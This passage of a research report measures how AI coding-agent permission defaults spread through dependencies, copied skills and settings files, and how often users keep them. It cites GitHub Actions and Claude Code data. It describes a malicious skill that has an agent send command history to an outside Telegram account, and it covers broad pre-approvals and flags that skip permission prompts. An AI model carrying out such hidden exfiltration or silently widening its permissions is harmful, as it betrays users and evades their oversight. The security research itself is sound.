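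The graph leaves out packages unrelated to language models, so it omits any path through a general-purpose library. It is therefore shallower than a full npm tree, but the missing paths may matter little for permission defaults, because a general-purpose library rarely configures an agent. The Maven results also suggest that long chains add little. Mir and colleagues found 94 percent of the releases with callable vulnerable code by searching no more than three layers deep. A more serious limitation is that the 2025 snapshot has no separate category for agents.

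Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADK Arena*, looked at agent frameworks specifically. They examined the package files and source code of 51 Python frameworks and found 54 links between them, excluding those used only in tests and examples. The code and the package files frequently disagreed:

| Type of link between frameworks | Number |
|---|---|
| Declared in the package files and imported in the code | 6 |
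| Imported in the code but not declared | 40 |
| Declared but not imported | 8 |

A map built from package files alone would show 14 links, 8 of which match no import in the code, and would miss the other 40. An undeclared import works only if the user has installed the other framework separately, so many of these undeclared links are probably optional integrations. They can still carry a default in deployments that use both frameworks. An investigator has to read the source code as well as the registry to find them.

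The network is also clearly centred on LangChain and LlamaIndex. Fourteen other frameworks link to LangChain, five of them through a dependency they both declare and import. Ten link to LlamaIndex, all through undeclared imports. Eighteen frameworks have no links to any other. Outside this group, GitHub listed about 279,700 repositories that depend on LangChain, compared with fewer than 200 for the median framework. But GitHub's list is incomplete. It showed no count for Google's Agent Development Kit, although a search of dependency files returned about 4,900 matches.

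MCP servers add a kind of link that package graphs do not contain. A project can name a server in a configuration file, and the harness starts the server or connects to it when the agent runs. For example, RedisInsight, a database tool, names GitHub's MCP server in its `mcp.json` file. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,200 such declarations and matched 5,975 of them to known server projects. It also recorded 662,693 declared dependencies for 78,302 candidate servers, but only from files in each project's top folder, so the dataset contains direct dependencies but not the packages they depend on. The accuracy of the matches has not yet been measured, and a declaration does not prove that anyone ran the server.

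*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 8,060 servers, found that servers written in the same programming language tend to share the same few libraries. Java servers overwhelmingly use Spring, a general web framework. A default in such a library could directly reach a large share of servers, with few layers to override it.

Two broader measurements show roughly how much a list of direct dependencies leaves out. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) reports that 48 AI infrastructure projects declared 4,664 packages, and that the total rose to 11,508 when their dependencies were followed. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a study by Arafat in which a single declared dependency expanded to a median of 8 to 10 transitive packages across ten ecosystems. The second ratio is larger partly because the first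 comes from a combined total, which counts a library only once even when many projects use it.

None of these studies reconstructs full installed trees for agent frameworks the way Liu and colleagues did for npm, and none measures how often an intermediate package overrides a permission default. The value of 0.2 for *q* is therefore only an illustration. Estimating *q* would require sampling packages that build on a particular framework and checking the code in which each one creates an agent.

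### When overrides are not independent

The formula assumes that one layer's choice is unrelated to the next layer's, which is unlikely. A developer who cares about permissions will probably choose packages whose authors care about them too. The applications that Majeed and colleagues studied show a similar pattern within a single layer. If approval steps and lists of permitted tools were unrelated, about 14 percent of applications would lack both, but 20.0 percent did.

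Such clustering helps a default survive. Suppose half of all chains consist of packages that never override it, and the other half consist of packages that each override it with probability 0.4. The average override probability is still 0.2, but the default survives four layers in about 56 percent of chains instead of 41 percent, because the overrides are concentrated in half of the chains.

Overrides could also coincide less often than chance predicts, which would remove the default from more chains. If `mail-agent` already makes the agent ask before running commands, the developer of `ticket-bot` has little reason to set the same thing again. Even if we know that each of four layers overrides the default in 20 percent of chains, the default could survive in anywhere from 20 percent of chains, if no two layers override the same chain, to 80 percent, if all four override the same ones.

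A better method is to measure each layer only in the chains where the default has arrived unchanged. Suppose an investigator traces 100 chains and the first layer overrides the default in 30. The second layer overrides it in 7 of the remaining 70, and the third in 3 of the remaining 63. The default survives in 60 of the 100 chains, which matches the product of the three survival rates, 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.60. This calculation does not assume that the layers are independent, because each rate is measured only in chains where the earlier layers kept the default. However, it requires the investigator to follow whole chains, which is much more work than sampling packages one at a time.

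Shared packages also make it harder to predict how many applications will keep a default, even if the average is right. Suppose 1,000 applications each receive a framework through a different intermediate package, and each package has an independent 20 percent chance of overriding the default. About 800 applications will keep it, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than about 25. If all 1,000 use the same intermediate package, the expected number is still 800, but either all of them will keep the default or none will. Agent frameworks look closer to the second case, given how many of them link to LangChain. An investigator should therefore read the code of the largest intermediate packages individually and sample only the many small ones.

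Finally, a default can reach one application by several paths. Hu and colleagues counted 35,667 places in their graph where two routes leave the same package and meet again at another. The effect on a default depends on where the framework stores the setting. If each agent has its own setting, at least one agent in the application runs under the default as long as one path preserves it. With two completely separate paths that each have a 41 percent chance of preserving the default, the probability that at least one does is 65 percent, and with eight it would be nearly 99 percent. Real paths share packages, so the true figures would be lower. If the framework keeps a single setting for the whole program, extra paths make the default less likely to survive, because an override on any one of them can change the value for every agent.

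## Tracking defaults that spread by copying

A dependency graph contains links that developers declare in package files or write as imports in code. Copying a file creates neither, so when a team copies a skill folder into its repository, npm records nothing. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires only a name and a description. Authors may add a version number under an optional `metadata` field, but the standard has no field for where a copy came from. An investigator has to compare the files themselves to find out how far a permission setting in a skill, template or settings file has spread.

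### How often copies follow the original

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to skills after developers copy them. They collected 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh and 23,199 from the repositories of ordinary GitHub projects, and matched 3,709 of the project skills to an original in the registry. About 70 percent of these copies were practically identical to the original.

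They then examined the history of 2,462 copies related to software engineering, up to May 4, 2026. Developers had never edited 1,295 of them, and 40.2 percent of these unedited copies had missed at least one update to the original. For another 689 copies, both the copy and the original had changed, and 429 of these copies lacked the original's new text. In total, the originals changed in about 1,210 cases, and the copy lacked the new text in about 950 of them, or 79 percent. This slightly overstates the problem, because a copy with only part of an update could count as lacking it. On the other hand, the copies had little time to become outdated. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*), so the copies were at most about seven months old.

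Many of the missed updates probably had nothing to do with permissions. But developers also rarely adjusted permissions when they copied a skill. They made three quarters of the 2,462 copies without changing anything. In a sample of 188 changed copies, Gao and colleagues found 24 with edits in a category that covers both permissions and environment setup. A pre-approval in the original will therefore nearly always be in the copy too.

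Some skills do receive updates. Claude Code can download the skills a user has enabled on claude.ai, and Anthropic says Claude Code checks for changes about every ten minutes while the user is working. These skills spread by central control, although they are ordinary folders on disk.

A copied file can also stay the same while the software it starts changes. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 repositories with assembled agent setups and found 260 that named an MCP server's package without pinning its version. A copy of such a file may start a newer version of the server next month.

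The number of skills has grown quickly, but the published counts can't be read as a single series because they cover different sources. Pandey and colleagues cite two crawls of the same marketplace, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. They also cite a March 2026 study that found 238,180 unique skills on three platforms and GitHub. In July, *@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 56,804 in 1,133 GitHub repositories, a lower number because the search was narrower. Counts of unique skills are also the wrong measure of spread, because they exclude copies.

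### Duplicate configuration files on GitHub

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked for copied configuration files in 10,008 public GitHub repositories in June 2026. The sample contained 6,145 agent configuration files, including `CLAUDE.md` files, Cursor rules and the contents of `.claude` folders. Madatha reports three main results:

- 10.1 percent of the tracked files were exact duplicates across independent repositories.
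- 75.5 percent of the pairs of copies crossed organisations.
- 58 percent of the agent configuration files had a single commit, so nobody had changed them since adding them.

The 10.1 percent is a share of about 30,581 files, which include both agent files and 24,436 GitHub Actions workflows, files that automate tasks such as building and testing software. The 3,075 duplicates also combine both kinds, so the share of agent files that are duplicates could be anywhere from zero to about half. The 10.1 percent excludes files shared only through forks, which are copies of whole repositories that GitHub links to the original. With forks included, the share was 18.75 percent.

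The 75.5 percent figure includes forks and counts pairs, so popular templates dominate it. A template in 100 repositories produces 4,950 pairs, while a template in only two repositories produces one. The sample's 10,008 repositories belonged to 9,357 organisations, so two repositories chosen at random would almost always belong to different organisations. The result confirms that files spread between organisations, but it suggests that copying within an organisation is much more common than chance would predict.

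Madatha warns that the agent files were young, which makes the single-commit figure hard to interpret. Their median age was 4 months, compared with 17 months for the workflows. The median agent file had one commit and the median workflow had seven, but the median commits per month were 0.4 and 0.6. Among files first added since the start of 2024, they were 0.4 and 0.75. People do seem to revise agent files less often, but the difference is much smaller than the raw counts suggest. The agent files came from 846 repositories, about seven from each, so the habits of a few projects could also have shifted the result.

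The study's weakest result concerns permissions. Fewer than 1 percent of the agent files appeared to declare any, but the parser found only 31 correct matches, along with 6 false ones, and Madatha calls the finding only indicative. The parser probably missed many declarations. Gao and colleagues found the pre-approval field in 12.5 percent of the skills in ordinary projects. At that rate, if even a tenth of the 5,441 Claude files in Madatha's sample were skills, they would contain about 68 declarations, but the parser found only 28 in all the Claude files.

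### A field that removes prompts

The pre-approval field is called `allowed-tools`. The example in the Agent Skills standard, `allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, pre-approves all git commands, all uses of the data-processing program jq, and reading files. The standard labels the field experimental and allows support to vary between agents. When the standard appeared in December 2025, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified".

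When a Claude Code user runs a skill containing that line, the harness lets the agent call `git push` without asking the user, unless a deny or ask rule applies. If the agent calls `curl` to download a file, the harness treats the call as it would without the skill. Anthropic says the pre-approval ends when the user sends the next message and applies again whenever the skill is invoked. A separate field, `disallowed-tools`, removes tools while a skill is active, but it is specific to Claude Code and not part of the standard.

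Anyone who copies a skill's folder also copies its tool permission, because the `allowed-tools` field is in the skill's main file. Claude Code requires consent for allow rules in a project's shared settings file, but not for the copied permission. It applies that permission even during an unattended run in a folder the user has never trusted. Organisations can prevent this with a managed setting that makes Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills.

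Kapner and colleagues searched for broad pre-approvals, which allow any shell command or any use of a program that can itself run code, such as `Bash(python:*)`. They found skills with these pre-approvals in 101 of the 2,660 assembled setups and in 19 of 511 repositories that mainly hold skills. Settings files granted broad permissions in 67 setups. Counting each setup once, 165 setups, or 6.2 percent, had broad permissions in a skill, a settings file or both. The search favoured repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools, so the share among private company projects could be quite different.

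### What skills can do and what they declare

In an October 2026 study, Pandey and colleagues compared the pre-approvals in 6,309 marketplace listings with what the skills could do. A language model read each skill's files and inferred its capabilities. Half of the skills could run shell commands, 35 percent could read files, 31 percent could write them, and 31 percent could send data over the network. Credential access appeared in 13 percent. Most of the 770 lists of pre-approved tools did not match the skill:

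| Pre-approved tools compared with capabilities | Listings | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 166 | 22% |
| Only leave something out | 300 | 39% |
| Only include something unneeded | 147 | 19% |
| Do both | 157 | 20% |

Of the lists, 457 (59 percent) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39 percent) overstated it. The comparison covered only five kinds of capability because the field cannot express access to credentials or environment variables.

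Skills more often list too few tools than too many, but listing too many matters more for permission defaults. If an author leaves out the shell, the harness still handles shell commands under the user's own settings, so the omission removes no prompts. It only misleads a reviewer who reads the list as a full inventory, which the standard does not define it as. An unnecessary entry removes prompts for a tool the skill does not need, and every copy of the skill removes them too.

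Earlier research on Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found that developers mostly requested too many permissions. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Android blocks an app from using a permission it did not request, so a missing request breaks a feature and the developer is likely to notice during testing. An extra request breaks nothing, so it can easily stay. A skill that omits a tool still works, at worst after a permission prompt, which the author may not see if their own allow rules already cover the command.

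The field restricts nothing on either of the marketplaces ClawHub and skillsmp, so authors can under-declare a skill's capabilities on both, but they do so at different rates. On ClawHub, 88 percent of the lists understated the skill's capabilities, compared with 31 percent on skillsmp. The general claim that skill authors under-declare therefore depends heavily on ClawHub. Authors also tended to leave out shell and network access, but they listed file reading unnecessarily more often than they omitted it.

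These percentages apply only to the sample, because the researchers deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones. One publisher supplied 266 listings, while the median publisher supplied one. A model inferred the skills' capabilities from their files. When the researchers ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, they recorded shell use for only 518, or 8 percent, though a single session exercises only a small part of a skill. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

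*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills do more than the user's current request requires. One real skill, `deep-work`, records periods of concentrated work and graphs them. When a user asks for the graph, the skill also instructs the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside Telegram account.

To find such cases, their program maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code and picks out those that do not fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates requests a user might make and runs the skill with the suspicious action removed. The action counts as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. The researchers collected 110,046 skills and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. The program found suspicious actions in 8,328 of these and confirmed 6,590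 as over-privileged, or 9.6 percent of the skills kept.

This figure cannot be compared with the 59 percent that understate their capabilities, because a skill may do more than the user asked, or only what the user asked, whether or not it lists its tools accurately. The error in the 9.6 percent is also uncertain. On a test set of 200 hand-labelled skills, the program scored 94.53 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. But half of the test skills were over-privileged. If only about a tenth of marketplace skills are, the same error rates would produce more false alarms for each real case.

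### Finding the copies

An investigator who wants to trace a copied permission setting can combine the methods of these studies:

1. Collect the relevant files, and record each one's repository, commit history and, if the repository is a fork, its parent.
2. Compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any character changes. Files with the same hash are exact copies.
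3. Search the remaining files for near-duplicates.
4. Compare names, text and dates to work out which file the copies came from.
5. Read the permission setting in every copy, and check what it does in the relevant version of the harness.

For the third step, Madatha used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two files share by the number that appear in either. Two files counted as near-duplicates if the result was at least 0.80. Checking all 30,581 files against one another would take about 468 million comparisons, so Madatha first used MinHash, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, to select likely pairs.

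For the fourth step, Gao and colleagues first looked for skills with the same name. They then found the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and calculated

similarity = 2 × length of the sequence / combined length of the two texts.

They accepted a link if the similarity was at least 0.1. Their check supported this threshold, though it looks low. Among 30 sampled pairs with scores from 0.1 to 0.3, 28 were real copies, and among 30 pairs with scores below 0.1, none were. The check didn't cover renamed copies, because those never reached the comparison.

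| Method | Copies it misses | Files it wrongly links |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Any copy with an edit, even an extra space | Files that the same tool generated independently |
| Near-duplicate search | Heavily rewritten copies, and some pairs that MinHash filters out | Short or formulaic files that look alike |
| Name and text matching | Renamed copies | Skills with a common name and standard phrases |

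None of these methods proves which file came first. The earliest public commit is a reasonable guess, but two similar files may both come from a private template. A record of the source would show where each copy came from. Yin and colleagues propose a protocol that adds a two-line `.source` file to each saved skill, giving its origin and revision. Only skills saved through that protocol have the file, so most existing copies lack it.

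Near-duplicate search is also particularly unreliable for comparing permissions. Suppose two settings files each contain 300 distinct words and differ only in that one has "ask" where the other has "allow". They share 299 of the 301 distinct words across both files, so their similarity is 0.99, but only one makes the agent wait for approval. An investigator can use similarity to find related files but should not assume that they contain the same setting.

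Settings can also be hard to read correctly. Kapner and colleagues' program originally counted `find` with a wildcard as permission to run any program, because that file-search command has an `-exec` option that runs other commands. But Claude Code does not automatically approve that option under a wildcard rule. The team wrote a second program to check the first, but it made the same mistake because they had written both with the same misunderstanding of the harness. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

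The researchers also had trouble removing duplicates. They grouped repositories partly by name, description and component list, and they warn that this can both leave copies of a shared template in the data and merge unrelated repositories. For a study of spread, it is better to keep every copy and record its group, so that the investigator can report both how many distinct templates there are and how many repositories use each one.

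Public searches cannot find copies in private repositories or in personal skill folders on users' machines, so the count is a lower limit on the number of copies. The number of deployments can differ from the number of copies, because one shared file can configure the agents of a whole team or of nobody. If a copied file explicitly sets the permission mode, the investigator should subtract the deployments that use that file from the estimate, based on the dependency graph, of how many run under the framework's default.

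## Measuring how many users keep a default

Overrides in intermediate packages and copied settings files both take deployments out of a default's reach. The remaining deployments receive the default, but their users can still change it. The retention rate is the share that don't:

retention rate = deployments that keep the default / deployments that receive it

Suppose 1,000 deployments contain `agent-core`, and an intermediate package or a copied file sets the permission mode in 400 of them. Of the other 600, 450 keep the framework's default, so the retention rate is 450/600, or 75 percent. Dividing by 1,000 would give 45 percent, and multiplying that figure by the chance that the default survives the dependency layers would account for the 400 overridden deployments twice.

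### What counts as keeping a default

Some users write the default value into their own settings file. Their agents behave exactly like those of users who set nothing, so a count of deployments running under that value today should include them. But a new default wouldn't affect them, because the harness would keep using the value in their file, so a forecast of what the new default would change should leave them out. An investigator should therefore record both whether a value is in force and whether anyone set it.

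Claude Code stores Manual mode under the value `default`, but Anthropic has made auto mode the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions. A settings file that sets the mode to `default` therefore starts those sessions in Manual mode rather than keeping the built-in default.

Users can also keep the default mode but remove most of its effect. For example, someone in Manual mode with the allow rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python script without asking. This person counts as keeping the default if researchers measure only the mode, but not if they also consider allow rules. Both definitions are defensible, but they produce very different retention rates for the same product.

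### Reading settings files

According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes a terminal session's starting mode from a command-line flag if there is one, then from a settings file, and otherwise from the built-in default. A deployment keeps the default if neither a flag nor a settings file sets the mode. Settings files alone can't show whether a user keeps the default, because someone who starts every session with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` may have no permission setting in any file.

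A file can also contain a value that has no effect. If a project's settings file sets the mode to `bypassPermissions`, which skips permission prompts, Claude Code ignores it and starts the session in Manual mode. This prevents a repository from turning off prompts for everyone who opens it. A search for `bypassPermissions` would therefore wrongly count such projects as having loosened the default.

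Settings files also record only some approvals. Answering "don't ask again" to a shell command adds an allow rule to the project's local settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`. According to Anthropic, an approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends and is not saved there.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these local files from public GitHub repositories and counted the permissions in them:

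| Permission in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Add files to a git commit | 32.6% |
| Delete files with `rm`, any arguments | 22.2% |
| Fetch or send data with `curl`, any address | 21.3% |
| Push commits to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| Run any Node.js script | 14.4% |
| Start a new shell | 2.6% |
| Any deny rule | 1.1% |

These shares show which rules people accept once they start saving rules, but they aren't enough to calculate a retention rate. Claude Code typically creates the file when a user saves an approval, so a user who never loosened anything may have no file to collect. Developers also normally keep local settings out of shared repositories, as UpGuard acknowledges, so the sample consists of people who included them. UpGuard's figure of 4,101 "users" who allowed `rm` is a count of files, and one user can have files in several projects.

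Likewise, the 1.1 percent for deny rules may not mean that people rarely tighten a setting. The permission prompt has no option that saves a deny rule, so a user has to write one deliberately, and may well put it in a personal or shared settings file that UpGuard did not collect.

A company with access to its employees' machines can avoid most of these problems. It can list all installations, including those with no settings file, and check the settings files and launch commands on a random sample of them.

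### Reading logs and usage data

Logs show what happened in a session, whatever the settings files contain. Claude Code can export them through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and measurements from software. According to Anthropic, it logs an event for each permission decision, with one of six sources:

| Source in the log | What happened in an interactive terminal session |
|---|---|
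| `config` | Claude Code decided without a prompt |
| `hook` | A custom script decided |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved once, or for the session |
| `user_permanent` | The user approved and saved an allow rule |
| `user_reject` | The user refused |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt |

The `config` value is the difficult one to interpret because it covers allow and deny rules, company policy, the permission mode, earlier approvals in the same session and tools that are always safe, and the event doesn't record which of them applied. A session with only `config` decisions could belong to a user who bypasses all prompts, a user in Manual mode with a long list of allow rules, or a user whose agent only read files. A separate event records each change of permission mode during a session, which helps to tell these cases apart.

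The same source can mean different things in different programs. In the interactive terminal, `user_permanent` appears only when the user saves a rule, and later uses appear as `config`. In applications built on the Agent SDK, later uses also appear as `user_permanent`, so combining `user_permanent` counts from the two would mix people's decisions with automatic repetitions of them. Since version 2.1.216, Claude Code has logged failed permission requests as `config` instead of `user_reject`, so a fall in recorded refusals around that release may not reflect a change in user behavior.

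Codex's logs are more convenient. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), a practitioner's guide, lists an event that Codex emits once per session with the approval policy and sandbox mode in force. An investigator can compare these values with the installed release's defaults to calculate the share of sessions that match them. This comparison can't separate users who set nothing from users who explicitly chose the default value, so the investigator also needs to check the settings files.

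Vendors can measure retention across all their users, but mainly for their own products. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For agents that other developers had built on its public interface, it saw only individual tool calls and could not reliably link them into sessions. It had its model Claude judge from the context of 998,481 tool calls whether a person was involved. Claude judged that a person was involved in 73 percent, which is probably too high, since manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Even perfect judgements would not show the framework's permission setting or whether the developer had changed it.

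It is best to follow the same deployments over time, because new users can change the overall rate even if nobody changes a setting. Suppose 60 percent of experienced users keep a default and 80 percent of new users do. If newcomers double a user base that was all experienced users, the overall rate rises from 60 to 70 percent. Growth this fast is realistic, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

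### What experiments on defaults found

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults for decades in other fields, such as organ donation, pensions and shopping. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out condition, where the option applied unless people declined it, with an opt-in condition, where they had to choose it. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

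Results varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, 10 were not statistically significant and 2 were negative. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The ease of staying with the default made no significant difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that their measure was rough and that few studies varied the effort of switching.

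The 27 points are the difference between the share of people who keep an option when it is the default and the share who choose it unprompted, so they don't show how many users keep a default. The difference would be the same if those shares were 95 and 68 percent or 40 and 13 percent. The result is good evidence that a permission default will influence what people run, but a retention rate for a particular product has to be measured on that product or a very similar one.

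### GitHub's change to the Actions token

One of the closest parallels to agent permission defaults is a permission default in GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's workflow files. A workflow might test new code and then post the result to a chat channel, often using components called *actions* that other people wrote.

When a workflow starts, GitHub issues it a temporary credential, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets it act on the repository. According to *Granite* (2025), a study of how to enforce the token's permissions, the token gets only the permissions declared in the workflow file, or the repository's default permissions if the file declares none. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022) explains that administrators can make this default permissive or restricted.

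GitHub's original default gave the token read and write access. This was convenient, but it let a compromised action change the project's code. GitHub eventually judged the default "too permissive" and replaced it with a read-only token. It made the change in February 2023, according to Palo Alto Networks.

GitHub left existing enterprises, organisations and repositories unchanged when it introduced the new default. New enterprises, new independent organisations and new repositories in personal accounts got the read-only token. A new organisation inside an enterprise, or a new repository inside an organisation, inherited its parent's setting, so the old default could keep spreading. For example, if an organisation from 2019 never changed its setting, a repository it creates in 2026 still starts with write access.

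Palo Alto Networks then examined the 2,000 most-starred public projects that used GitHub Actions, which had about 6,000 workflows in total. Its researchers built a program that analyzes an action's code to determine which permissions the action needs. About half of the 1,000 most popular actions needed none, because they never used the repository. The researchers then compared the permissions the actions needed with the permissions that tokens received, which are recorded in the projects' build logs.

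Eighty percent of the projects specified no permissions in their workflows. The repository setting could still have restricted the token, but 86 percent of these projects, or about 69 percent of all the projects, had more permission than their actions needed. The share that kept full write access by not specifying permissions is probably at most 69 percent, because a token can have more permission than an action needs without having write access to everything.

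Of the projects that explicitly limited their tokens' permissions, 36 percent still granted too much, often because they set one list of permissions for a whole workflow when its parts had different needs. The company also reports that 93 percent of the projects had at least one over-permissive workflow, but its other figures account for only 76 percent. That total combines the 69 percent of projects that set no permissions with the about 7 percent that set them too broadly (36 percent of the 20 percent that set them explicitly). The difference may come from projects that specified permissions in some workflows but not in others.

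These figures come from a single point in time. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compared two versions of each of 18,938 workflows from 5,246 active open-source repositories to find out whether developers were changing their habits. The earlier versions came from a dataset collected in late 2022.

| Permissions in the workflow file | December 2022 | September 2024 |
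|---|---|---|
| None specified | 16,036 (84.7%) | 14,192 (74.9%) |
| Specified for the whole workflow | 1,710 (9.0%) | 2,944 (15.5%) |
| Specified for individual jobs | 1,192 (6.3%) | 1,802 (9.5%) |

The number of silent workflows fell by 1,844, or 11.5 percent, in 21 months. At that rate, it would take about ten years for half of them to specify permissions. Even so, developers paid more attention to permissions than to some other risks. The number of workflows that used an unpinned action from an unverified author fell by only about 5 percent.

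These data don't support crediting the new default for the improvement, because Huang and Lin selected only projects created before 2023, and the February 2023 change did not apply to them. The decline reflects developers adding permissions to their files, perhaps because GitHub and others kept recommending it. The sample also excludes workflows that developers added or deleted between the two dates, and it covers only projects with at least 100 stars, whose maintainers may be more attentive than most.

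A workflow that doesn't specify permissions doesn't necessarily have write access. Huang and Lin read the workflow files but not the repository settings, so some of the 74.9 percent may have had a read-only token because an administrator had restricted it. Their figure measures how many workflows left the decision to the repository. The share that kept write access must be lower, but calculating it would require the repository settings or the build logs.

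*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found a similar result in a separate sample, with no permissions in 71.2 percent of workflows. Because the workflows were different, this does not show a further decline from 74.9 percent. The paper also describes write access as GitHub's default, more than two years after that stopped being true for new organisations.

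In the same paper, 96.3 percent of the workflows set no time limit for jobs, which left GitHub's default of 360 minutes in place. Developers kept this default far more often than they kept the default token permissions in the same files. Retention rates differ between settings, so a rate measured for time limits or token permissions may be a poor guide to how many people keep an approval prompt.

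### Claude Code's ask-first default

Claude Code offers the opposite case, a restrictive default that many users loosened. Until August 2026, it normally started in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people had been using it:

- By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
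- 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

By the second figure, at most 38 percent of users had kept the default in the strict sense of never having bypassed the prompts or silenced one for a shell command. The true share is probably lower, because some of these users may have written allow rules by hand. By a looser standard that counts only the starting mode, up to 75 percent of sessions could have kept the default, though some of those will have started in other modes that prompt less often.

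The strict standard is arguably too strict, since a person who once told Claude Code not to ask again about `npm test` has made only a small, sensible exception. However, Anthropic reports that many of the rules were broad. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed a program such as Python or Node.js that can itself run almost anything. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule (48 of the 49.5 percent) had a very broad one, which seems unlikely because the prompt itself offers narrow rules. If they are shares of users with a rule, about 24 percent of all users had a very broad one.

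These figures come from the vendor, Anthropic, which published them to explain why it was replacing the default with automated review. They are still the most direct measurements available of how many people keep an agent's permission default.

Use of full auto-approval appears to rise with experience. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that people gradually come to trust the agent, and that some may be adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

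The curve may also reflect who the experienced users are. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been inclined to turn off the prompts from the start. If so, ordinary users would not necessarily do the same as they gained experience. Tracking the same people from their first session would separate the two explanations.

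The share of users who keep a default does not measure how much protection it provides. People still paid attention after loosening the default. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of its turns, and experienced users did so in about 9 percent. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. Users who kept the default did not necessarily review actions carefully, since users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to refuse when the question seemed worth considering.

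### Why restrictive defaults wear away

Keeping a permissive default takes no effort, because the workflow runs without interruption and users don't see the risk until something goes wrong. An ask-first default interrupts users each time the agent tries to do something that no rule covers, so even those who start with no opinion about permissions will have many occasions to form one.

The prompt also makes the default easy to change. Two of the four options in Anthropic's example of a shell prompt reduce future prompts, one by saving an allow rule and the other by switching the session to auto mode. Choosing either takes one keystroke, the same as approving the command. GitHub's old default gave users no such occasion to change it, because a workflow with too much permission runs as well as one with the right amount.

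Tightening permissions also takes more knowledge than loosening them. A Claude Code user who wants fewer prompts doesn't have to look anything up, but a developer who wants to restrict a token must first find out what each action needs. Palo Alto Networks points out that there is no central place to find this information. If the developer grants too little access, the workflow breaks.

Users could quickly abandon a default that interrupts them. In a simple model, a user has a probability *p* of switching off the prompts each time one appears, so the chance that they are still on after *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is half a percent, about 61 percent of users would keep the default after 100 prompts and about 8 percent after 500.

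If one in five remaining users turned off the prompts in every 50 sessions, only about 4 percent would still have them after 750. In Anthropic's data, a little under 60 percent of sessions still ran without full auto-approval at that point. The most likely explanation is that some people turn the prompts off almost immediately and many others never do. Researchers therefore can't project retention from an early measurement by simply assuming a straight-line decline or a constant rate of decay.

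The experiments that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected mostly concern one-time choices, such as whether to join a pension plan. People who kept the default were not asked again several times an hour, as users with an ask-first setting can be. The finding that defaults are powerful therefore applies best to permissive settings, which also go unnoticed once in place. It probably overstates how many users will keep an ask-first setting.

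Whether users keep a restrictive default should depend mainly on whether it keeps interrupting them. A read-only token may stop a new workflow once, after which the developer adds the missing permission and never thinks about it again. A sandbox like Codex's doesn't prompt the user as long as the agent stays inside it. I expect more users to keep either of these defaults than to keep a prompt before every command. The GitHub studies don't test this, because none of them measured how many new organisations switched their read-only token back to write access.

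For the same reason, the gap between the GitHub and Claude Code figures can't be attributed to the direction of the default alone. The two cases also differ in their users, in what is at stake and in what the researchers counted. A better test would compare coding agents with each other. OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder by default, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. It asks for permission mainly when the agent reaches outside the folder, reads a file of secrets or gets stuck in a loop. If the argument about interruptions is right, far fewer users should have tightened OpenCode's default than loosened Claude Code's.

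### Users, sessions, projects and workflows

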